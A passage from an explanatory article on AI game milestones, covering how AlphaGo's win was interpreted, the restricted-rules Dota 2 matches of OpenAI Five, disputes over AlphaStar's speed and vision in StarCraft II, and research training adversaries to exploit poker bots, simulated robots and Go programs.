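| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 79% |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 82% |

These percentages are rough, because the ratings come mostly from very fast games between programs. Even so, the same program ranges from almost hopeless against Fan Hui to a clear favourite, depending on its hardware. DeepMind played him with the 176-GPU version, which had 22 times as many GPUs as the largest single machine, or about four and a half doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, a single machine would have taken about nine years to become that fast, but DeepMind avoided the wait by using more machines.

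Brundage concluded that it was unclear how much better AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equal hardware. In the ablation tests, the networks appear more important than his conclusion implies.

On one machine, AlphaGo's rating was 2,890 with its networks. Without them it was 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's 1,929. But the effect of the networks is hard to separate from the effect of the hardware, because the networks were only practical with many GPUs.

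In the summer of 2017, the Japanese program Zen and the Taiwanese program CGI each beat a top-ranked professional, Chou Chun-hsun, 2–0 in even games, according to computer-go.info. Their teams had DeepMind's paper to learn from and might have needed longer without it, but a gap of under two years makes it hard to believe that AlphaGo's method was ten years ahead of its time. Brundage's estimate that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule seems about right.

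### How people read the win

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers. Francesca Rossi of IBM had not expected the result so soon, and thought the techniques were general enough to use outside games. Stuart Russell of Berkeley was impressed but unsure that the win matched the defeat of Kasparov, since the best Go players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui. Bart Selman thought AlphaGo was a more significant advance in AI methods than Deep Blue, though Deep Blue still had the better result. These judgements were careful, and none of them gave a date for general AI.

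On the eve of the Seoul match, the press article *Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016) described Go as needing human-like "intuition" and presented the match as a test of how far AI had come. It opened with experts' expectation that machines could become smarter than humans within decades. A reader could easily take the result as evidence for that expectation, although the match tested only Go.

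South Korea's government responded within days, announcing on 17 March that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI research over five years, along with plans for a research centre backed by companies including Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. It was unclear at the time how much of the money was new.

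In China, the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories the country's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The timing fits his account, but a national plan takes many months to prepare, and Chinese officials may also have been responding to American AI strategy reports from late 2016.

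Such decisions are evidence of how important governments thought AI was, but they add nothing to what the match showed about AlphaGo. Even if the winning program contributes nothing to general AI, a game milestone may still hasten it by persuading governments and companies to put more money and staff into AI research.

### The case that it was a true signal

Hassabis argues that AlphaGo showed DeepMind had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. His first example is AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure. DeepMind then published predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins, and more than 3 million researchers have used them. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

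Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements in a formal language. Together with another system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A version of Gemini, Google's general model, reached gold-medal standard the next year with an approach he says was inspired by AlphaGo. He also says the latest Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's techniques to reason.

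The argument is strongest for mathematics. A proof checker, like the rules of Go, reliably determines whether each attempt succeeded, so a system can practise at enormous scale without a human to mark its work. A forecaster who asked in 2016 which other tasks had this property could have correctly named mathematics and some kinds of programming.

AlphaFold is a weaker example. It learned mainly from protein structures scientists had already determined, and it did not use self-play or AlphaGo's tree search. AlphaGo's main contributions to it were a team, a budget and the confidence to try neural networks on a famous problem. Hassabis also has an obvious stake in the story, and he chose the examples after seeing which projects had worked.

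AlphaGo was also part of a broader trend. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown roughly tenfold a year, mainly because researchers used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, had the largest training run in that trend. One lesson of AlphaGo, that learning systems improve with more computing power, applied far beyond games.

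### What it did not foretell

Nothing in the Go matches indicated that the next large advance would come from predicting text. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022. ITPro places AlphaGo a generation before these models but quotes a consultant who considers it an important precursor.

AlphaGo's successors could even have misled forecasters. AlphaGo had started by imitating people, but AlphaGo Zero did better without any human games, which suggested that AI would soon stop needing human data. Language models instead needed vast amounts of human writing. Their developers later added reinforcement learning, so their training was more like that of the original AlphaGo, which imitated people before it learned from practice.

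In February 2016, Brundage asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant that was highly competent with language, and said the question was difficult to answer. He also observed that researchers had so far found general ways to build narrow systems, and that building general systems was a separate problem. AlphaGo's success gave little information about how soon researchers would solve that problem.

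The win provided even less information about AlphaGo's robustness. DeepMind published its methods and many of AlphaGo's games but never released the program, so outsiders could not train an opponent against it to look for weaknesses. Researchers later trained opponents against KataGo, which uses similar methods, and found serious weaknesses. AlphaGo may have had them too. Its wins against professionals don't show whether it did, because those players were trying to play good Go and each had only a few games in which to find a flaw.

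## OpenAI Five: a Dota 2 victory under restricted rules

OpenAI was more open with OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, than DeepMind had been with its own systems. In April 2019, days after OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against it.

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the opposing base. Computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes. Heroes earn gold, mostly by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make them stronger. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Before it starts, the teams draft their heroes from a pool that held 117 in 2019. The draft matters a great deal because heroes'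 abilities combine in complicated ways.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each copy chose an action about 20,000 times a game, each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possibilities. Unlike AlphaGo, OpenAI Five chose its actions without searching through possible future moves.

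The network started with random settings and learned by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still beat strategies it no longer used. When OpenAI (2018) announced the project in June 2018, the system was playing 180 years' worth of games a day. By April 2019 it had played about 45,000 years' worth.

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and limits how far each update can change the player. A win or loss is a poor guide to which of 20,000 actions were good, so OpenAI's engineers also rewarded things that players generally consider useful, such as gaining gold and destroying buildings. They then had to decide how far each hero should benefit from its teammates' success. If hero *i* earned ρ<sub>i</sub> and the team's average was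 ρ̄, the hero received

r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄

The parameter τ sets how much of their reward the heroes share, from none at 0 to an equal split among all five at 1. The engineers raised τ during training, so the heroes learned first to fight and gather resources and then to work together.

Instead of screen images, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface at every step, describing health, positions and so on. A human player could find the same information, but only by moving around the map and clicking on things. Berner and colleagues used this design because they wanted to study strategy, and drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. They did not think it made the comparison with people much less fair. Hand-written rules also controlled which items were bought and the order in which heroes improved their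 abilities, so the results are evidence about fighting, movement and teamwork more than about playing Dota as a whole.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota system played a much smaller version of the game. In August 2017, it played one-on-one matches at The International, the annual world championship. Both sides used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and, as Dot Esports reported, fought only in the middle lane. The system beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage, days after beating Sumail Hassan, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0 in private.

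OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had beaten top professionals at one-on-one matches "under standard tournament rules". That description was fair, since some tournaments include such matches. But Guinness World Records left the one-on-one format out of its title, *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan was more careful in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017), where he suggested treating anything a demonstration does not show as not yet proven to work.

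OpenAI's announcement also credited the bot with learning to improvise in unfamiliar situations. Visitors to the championship soon found situations it could not handle. There were 50 prizes for beating it, and htxt reported that winners had claimed them all by the end of the night. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the announcement, describes three tricks that worked in over 1,000 public games:

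- Players repeatedly lured the creeps into chasing them just as they appeared. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Players bought two items that gave them a large speed advantage at the start, used it to get a quick first kill, and then needed only one more.
- Players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five of Shadow Fiend's damage spells in quick succession. OpenAI describes only this trick as needing a lot of skill.

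Sumail had called the bot unbeatable after his six games. It was very strong against someone playing good Dota, but a professional wouldn't normally try creep-luring. Irpan later pointed out that the public may also have faced an older version. One professional, Pajkatt, had already won a game by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI responded by adding that purchase to the bot's training. It expected it could counter the other tricks in much the same way. OpenAI wrote that the five-player game would require a system that could cope with strange situations it had never seen.

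### The matches of August 2018

The first version of OpenAI Five, in June 2018, played only games in which both teams used the same five heroes. The rules also excluded wards, which reveal parts of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams fight for a reward. Both are central to professional play. OpenAI acknowledged this, but said it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". Some press coverage was skeptical. Paez complained in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually* that the bots had been training on "easy mode".

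OpenAI lifted several restrictions before a public "benchmark" match on 5 August. OpenAI allowed wards and Roshan, and increased the pool to 18 heroes. It also slowed the bots' reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to a person's. But the rules still banned some items and all summoned units, and gave each hero its own invulnerable courier to deliver items. These are the main matches of OpenAI Five that followed:

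| Date | Opponents | Bots' result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Won 2–1 | One courier per hero; audience chose the bots' heroes in game three |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | Lost 1–2 | Extra couriers; normal draft from the limited pool |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games | One vulnerable courier per team; a third party chose the heroes |
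| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance, in private | Won all 10 games | One courier per team; drafts, preset line-ups and mirror matches |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning champions | Won 2–0 | One courier per team; draft from 17 heroes |

The benchmark match showed how much the draft could affect the result. OpenAI had trained the network to estimate its chance of winning and used these estimates to choose heroes (OpenAI, 2018). The network evaluated the opening moment of each of the 11 million possible match-ups, and a search program picked the best available hero at each turn. After the first draft, the network estimated a 95% chance of winning, though human observers thought the teams were about even. In the third game, the audience deliberately gave the bots a bad line-up. The network estimated a 2.9% chance of winning, and the bots lost.

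This way of drafting was practical only because the pool was small. There are about 4.9 million possible pairs of teams with 17 heroes, but about 22 quadrillion with all 117, far too many to evaluate one by one. Irpan (2019) noted that a full pool would need a learned method of drafting. The hero limit therefore meant that OpenAI Five could avoid a difficult part of the game and did not have to learn 100 more heroes.

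The extra couriers had the subtler effect of letting OpenAI Five's heroes stay near the enemy base and keep attacking, because five couriers constantly brought them healing items. In the normal game, a badly hurt hero usually has to break off an attack and recover. OpenAI acknowledged that the system developed its signature high-pressure style this way, and that many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. The early attacks were partly a response to an unusual rule, which an observer could mistake for a new insight into the game.

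Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's early style as risky. The bots tended to win quickly or, if the other team avoided fights at the start, lose slowly. The August 2018 matches fit this description. The bots' three wins all took less than 25 minutes and ended with the humans surrendering, while their five losses all took more than 35 minutes.

OpenAI replaced the extra couriers with a single vulnerable one days before The International. It called this the removal of its "last major restriction" compared with what professionals considered real Dota, although more than 80% of the heroes were still missing. Both games at the event were close. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* reported that OpenAI Five got more kills than paiN Gaming but gradually lost its towers, and seemed to lack the humans' long-term strategy.

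OpenAI didn't think the new courier rule caused these losses, and the other results mostly support that view. Team Secret had already beaten the bots when the bots still had the extra couriers and could draft their own heroes. In October OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium twice with a single courier and the line-ups from The International. Stronger opponents and too little training probably explain more of the losses than either rule change, though six days was a short time to train out a style that had depended on the extra couriers.

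### Beating the world champions

OpenAI Five beat OG in both games of their match on 13 April 2019, in 38 and 21 minutes. An evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that OpenAI Five was the better side. The ten private wins make the evidence much stronger. OG had won The International the previous August but, according to Irpan, one ranking placed it about 11th by then. He didn't think the ranking mattered much, because he expected OpenAI Five to surpass the top teams too with further training.

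OG tried to exploit the bots. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes an unorthodox line-up and a player who "cut" waves of creeps, killing them before they could reach the lane's front line. OG stayed competitive for a while but kept losing the large team fights. Despite its headline, the article mentions the banned items and the small hero pool.

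OpenAI (2019) also reported the limits of the win. After The International, it spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes, but play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of Dota players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match, and OpenAI had not worked out why. OpenAI therefore went back to a smaller pool.

This result deserves more weight than a more encouraging experiment that Berner and colleagues describe. In early training, a version with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. They suggested that a larger pool might need only about 20% more training to reach a similar level, but warned that the slowdown could get worse later. The attempt with 25 heroes gives some reason to think it would.

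### What the public found

After the match, OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. Irpan expected somebody among the public to find a strategy that the bots handled badly. To test whether anyone could, OpenAI ran OpenAI Five Arena from 18 to 21 April, in which 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The bots won 99.4% of the games and lost 42.

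OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the bots. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. But people often quit because they were losing, sometimes straight after a bad draft. Excluding those games assumes that humans would have won them as often as the games they finished, which is generous to the humans. The true win rate is probably between the two figures, both of which are extremely high.

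Some accounts reported the share of games won as a share of players defeated. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* did so in its title and also applied the 99.4% to the 4,075 completed wins, for which the rate is 99.0%. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot* made a similar mistake, and even Berner and colleagues write in one place of defeating 99.4% of human players. By coincidence, the figure is nearly right for players too. GamesBeat counted 115 people who beat the bots, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* counted 15,019 players in the competitive games, so about 99.2% did not win. The phrase "couldn't beat" is a more serious problem, because the average team played just over two games and most people had little chance to learn how to win.

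The human wins were concentrated. Only 29 teams won any games, and one of them won ten, almost a quarter of the total. The other 28 teams had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

ONE Esports reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the players used a consistent strategy. They spread out to attack along separate lanes and avoided team fights, which the bots usually won. They killed the bots' creeps before they could reach the human base, where buildings are much harder to damage if no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled poorly, to escape ambushes and attack buildings. They then bought items suited to destroying buildings and brought down the Ancient before the bots returned to defend it.

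Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so these players had almost certainly found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. OG had also tried cutting creeps, but it had only two games to find out what else it needed to do. The Arena players also benefited because OpenAI had turned off the bots' learning, so OpenAI Five could not adapt after repeated losses to the same plan, as a human team would have.

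OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits that affect hand-programmed bots. This seems fair, since the people who won were mostly very strong players. He also said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert". This claim is much harder to accept, because four days of human attempts had exposed one weakness and could not rule out others. OpenAI also reported that the final version won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. That is impressive average-case strength, but it evidently did not prevent a ten-game losing streak.

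Berner and colleagues are more cautious than Brockman. They write that a single win over the champions indicates a very high level of skill but "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges human players can present, and give this as their reason for running the Arena.

### What carried over when the game changed

Dota's publisher, Valve, regularly changes the rules, and OpenAI kept adding parts of the game that it had left out. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so the engineers modified the existing network with a method they called surgery, which they used more than twenty times in ten months. To add a new input, for example, they initially set its connections to zero. The enlarged network then played exactly as before, and further training taught it to use the new information. They phased in many changes to the game, starting with a small share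 of training games.

Much of what OpenAI Five had learned was still useful after a rule change, so OpenAI could move to a new version of Dota eight days before playing OG. But engineers had to adapt the system and train it further, whereas a professional player can read a list of rule changes and start adjusting in the next game.

OpenAI Five generalised in one way its developers had not expected. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could play alongside people without further training. In an exhibition at the OG event, human players who teamed up with the bots said they felt supported by them.

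By the time of the OG match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10^22 operations, almost a hundred times as much as for the one-on-one bot. This figure covers only the updates to the network, which made up about 30% of the cost, because playing the games was also expensive. Berner and colleagues then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. It took two months and about a fifth as much computing, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Much of the original computing had gone into working out how to build the system while the game kept changing.

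OpenAI began the project expecting to need new algorithms for long-term planning, but found that it mainly needed to run an existing one at a much larger scale. This was probably the most informative part of the result for forecasters. Anyone who thought that existing methods could not learn long-term strategy at any scale had good reason to reconsider, even though the hero pool was small.

How widely that lesson applies depends on where else such training is possible. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams that developers can simulate in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances. Most jobs are not contests of this kind, and few have a simulator that could supply 45,000 years of practice.

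## AlphaStar: StarCraft II and the dispute over a fair match

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar played by the game's full rules, so critics mostly complained about how much it could see and how fast it could act.

StarCraft II is usually played by two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to spend on more workers, buildings and an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. The game runs in real time, and players can see only the areas near their own units and buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. The races have different units and need different strategies, so professionals tend to specialise in one.

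### Ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, the only setup AlphaStar had trained for. This suited MaNa, whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg.

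In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind announced that the matches took place under professional conditions and "without any game restrictions". That was true of the rules, but a professional has to face all three races on a range of maps, which AlphaStar did not have to do in these matches. AlphaStar also received a list of every visible unit on the map, with its position and condition, whereas a human player has to move a camera to see them all. Irpan describes a game in which MaNa built Dark Templars, cloaked units that appear on screen only as a faint shimmer. AlphaStar started building units that could detect the Dark Templars the instant they came into range.

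DeepMind had also trained hundreds of versions of AlphaStar, called agents, and the two professionals never played the same one twice (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). In an ordinary five-game match, a professional can learn an opponent's habits and adjust. TLO and MaNa had much less chance to do so, so AlphaStar's ten wins are little evidence of whether a person could have learned to beat any one of these agents.

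During the broadcast, MaNa played an eleventh game live against a new agent that had to move a camera, and he won. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* and Newcomb's *Have Hope, Humanity* (2019) both combined all the games into one score. Two scores would have been clearer: 10–0 for the agents that saw the whole map and 0–1 for the agent that used a camera.

### Why actions per minute can mislead

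StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts commands and selections. DeepMind limited AlphaStar's APM to stop it from clicking "insanely fast", as Synced (2019) put it. In the matches, AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM, lower than both MaNa (390) and TLO (678).

But an average doesn't show short bursts of fast play. According to Irpan, the cap allowed 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allowed 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use all 50 in two seconds, a rate of 1,500 APM. Viewers saw bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM, far faster than they had seen from any human.

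People also waste many of their actions. Korzekwa found that in the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, MaNa's fastest five seconds (615 APM) were faster than AlphaStar's (495). But MaNa reached that speed early in the game, while switching his selection back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when nearly every action mattered. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his own play, his APM rose from 50 to 130, and he did about as well as before.

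TLO's average was even less meaningful, because he used keyboard settings that repeat commands very rapidly. DeepMind added a note about this five days after the broadcast and acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AlphaStar's actions were also more accurate, because it sent exact coordinates straight to the game and could not misclick.

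### Speed or strategy?

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. To test the claim about speed, Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals and found the players' fastest five-second stretches. Outside combat, players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM). In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and after allowing for repeated keystrokes and orders to the base, he could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 450. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa.

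This is good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than MaNa could, and that its speed affected the results. The figures are rough, because Korzekwa is not an expert player and had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle. They also cannot show whether AlphaStar would have lost at human speed. Korzekwa thinks speed probably decided the matches, but that this is harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

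Speed alone cannot explain AlphaStar's success. Irpan points out that earlier StarCraft programs used thousands of actions per minute and were still far below professional level. AlphaStar also had to judge when to attack and when to retreat, which it did well.

Speed and strategy are hard to separate because speed affects which strategies work. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, units that can jump short distances in and out of a fight. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers, but AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers so precisely that they wore down and destroyed all the Immortals. Building mostly Stalkers was a sound plan with that much control, though it would probably have been a mistake for a slower player.

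A later experiment suggests that speed can even make strategy harder to learn. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained agents under different speed limits and rated them in games against other agents. Halving the usual limit barely changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. They suggest that the faster agents spent more of their training refining battle tactics and less learning varied strategies. The experiment used the later version of AlphaStar and no human opponents, so it cannot show what decided the games against MaNa.

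### Two explanations for the live loss

In the live game, MaNa repeatedly flew a transport carrying two Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army back to defend, but it never countered the tactic effectively. MaNa used the time to build an army that could beat AlphaStar.

Rock Paper Shotgun noted that AlphaStar lost when it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages. Some evidence supports attributing the loss to the camera restriction. Korzekwa thought that the losing agent was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. Vinyals and colleagues later found that agents trained only to imitate people beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time without the camera restriction and 87% with it. However, DeepMind's internal ratings put the losing agent almost level with one trained to use the whole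 map.

The other explanation is that MaNa had adapted. He had already played AlphaStar five times and had a month to think about those games. The earlier agents may have had the same weakness, but nobody had tried this tactic on them.

One game cannot separate these explanations, because the interface, MaNa's experience and the amount of training all changed at the same time. The new agent had trained for 7 days, compared with 14 for the agents that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's tests, those December agents had won 94% of their games against the less-trained ones that beat TLO. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training mattered most, but he does not rule out adaptation.

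The loss may not need a special explanation. If AlphaStar had a 70% chance of beating MaNa in each game, it would still win five in a row about one time in six, and then lose the next game 30% of the time. To measure how much the camera mattered, DeepMind would have needed to play several games with each kind of agent, against both professionals who had practised against AlphaStar and professionals who had not.

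### A league of opponents

AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing in what DeepMind called a league. DeepMind used the league to address a known problem with plain self-play, in which an agent that trains only against its current self can forget how to beat its older strategies. Because StarCraft is highly non-transitive, such an agent may cycle through strategies, beating its previous version each time without getting any better.

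One remedy is to train against all past versions as well, but most of those games are wasted on opponents the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore made agent *A* meet a past player *B* with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(*A* beats *B*))<sup>*p*</sup>

where *p* is a positive number that controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. If *p* is 2, a player who beats *A* half the time comes up 25 times as often as one who beats it a tenth of the time.

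By October 2019, the league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past players, chosen by the formula above.
- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once they succeeded, or ran out of time, the league kept a copy as an opponent and reset them to the version that imitated people, so that they would look for a new weakness.
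- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

Like the adversarial policies that later beat KataGo, the exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. League training might therefore also help defend Go programs against such attacks.

By adding the exploiters, DeepMind conceded that a program playing to win against copies of itself will not find all its own weaknesses. It wrote in a second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) that even training against all past strategies had not been enough to produce strong agents. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared plain self-play with a mixture of self-play and games against past players. The two earned almost the same rating (1,519 and 1,540), but the self-play agent won only 46% of its games on average against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, compared with 71% for the mixture.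 Adding both kinds of exploiter then raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

Vinyals and colleagues also report that the main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and that the main agents did better against a separate set of test strategies. Both results suggest that the main agents became more robust, but neither rules out weaknesses that no exploiter found.

AlphaStar also depended heavily on human games. Without them, the same training reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. This was a useful correction to the impression that human games were unnecessary, which AlphaGo Zero had encouraged by learning Go better without them. Vinyals and colleagues describe their methods as widely applicable, but acknowledge that the imitation step works only where many human demonstrations exist.

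### The anonymous games

DeepMind next entered AlphaStar in StarCraft II's regular online rankings, known as the ladder. It now played all three races, with a separate network for each, and had to use the in-game camera. A new cap allowed it 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. Each action could count as up to three in the game's own APM figure, so the cap was looser than it sounds. AlphaStar's peak rate of effective actions in these games was well below that of human players. It could still select units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly. TLO judged the new conditions very fair, but by then he was advising DeepMind and was a co-author of the paper.

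The games took place on the European server in the summer of 2019. Players could agree to face AlphaStar but were not told which games were against it. The server's usual matchmaking system chose the opponents. AlphaStar lost its anonymity when some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind cut that round of testing short and used more accounts for the final one, in which AlphaStar played 30 games with each race.

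Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6,334 points for him. The last column below applies their formula to the difference between his rating and AlphaStar's.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Expected win rate against TLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 19% |

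These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked European players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with every race. That is a remarkable result, but more than a hundred players in Europe alone could still have been stronger. Thirty games also give only a rough rating.

In January, a PC Gamer headline called AlphaStar one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players, and Stokel-Walker (2019) wrote in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* that AI now outplayed humans at the game. The October claim about AlphaStar's strength was more modest, but it rested on much better evidence, from 90 games played with all three races, on four maps and with a camera.

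In January, DeepMind had estimated its best agents at about 7,000 points, at least 700 more than AlphaStar earned on the ladder. The tighter limits may explain much of the gap, which would mean that speed and vision had mattered more than DeepMind said. Or the January estimates, which came from games between agents, may have been poor predictors of results against people. If so, they were also weak evidence that the camera agent should have beaten MaNa.

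### Weaknesses that players found

Korzekwa looked at replays from accounts that players believed were AlphaStar. The agents sometimes blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck to a clearly failing plan. The professional player Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha described a game in which AlphaStar lost to an army of only air units. MaNa said in October that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

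The ladder games were a poor test of how serious these weaknesses were. Most opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and few could have practised against it. Vinyals and colleagues say that the games do not directly measure how exploitable the system is under repeated play. The AI researcher Dave Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen, and "not yet even close" to world-champion level.

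AlphaStar often played professionals on the ladder, but DeepMind did not follow these games with a formal match against the world's best player, as it had done in Go. In November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, the game publisher's convention, could play AlphaStar. Although it had just lost 29 of its 90 final games on the ladder, Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) called it nearly impossible to beat, which was probably true for most visitors.

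In early 2019, Korzekwa asked 20 people, mostly friends and colleagues, when an agent would clearly beat the best humans at StarCraft II while playing at human speed and using only the image on the screen. The median answer was two years. Two years later, no such agent had appeared, probably in part because DeepMind, which considered the StarCraft challenge complete, had stopped working towards one.

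## How a weak player was trained to beat the strongest Go programs

Researchers have also trained opponents similar to AlphaStar's exploiters against programs that no longer learn, to find out how badly a strong player can lose. Wang and colleagues trained the best-known example, an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

### Poker programs and simulated robots

In an early example from poker, Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested programs for a two-player form of Texas hold'em in which players can bet any amount they have. That game is too large to solve, so the programs' designers had grouped similar hands and approximately solved the resulting smaller game.

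Lisý and Bowling's attacker was given the probability that a poker program would make each bet with each hand, but could not see the program's hand. It used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each hand was from the bets so far, then chose the action with the highest expected winnings if nobody raised again. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

At the 2016 computer poker championship, less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. The attacker won more than 3 big blinds a hand from each of the four competition programs it faced, including the second- and third-placed programs from 2016, while a player who immediately folded every hand would lose only 0.75. The third-placed program was the least exploitable of the four, although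 it had lost its match against the second-placed one.

The poker attacker relied on its designers' knowledge of the game and on full access to the program's strategy. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues instead let an attacker learn by trial and error. It played against simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, with less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too.

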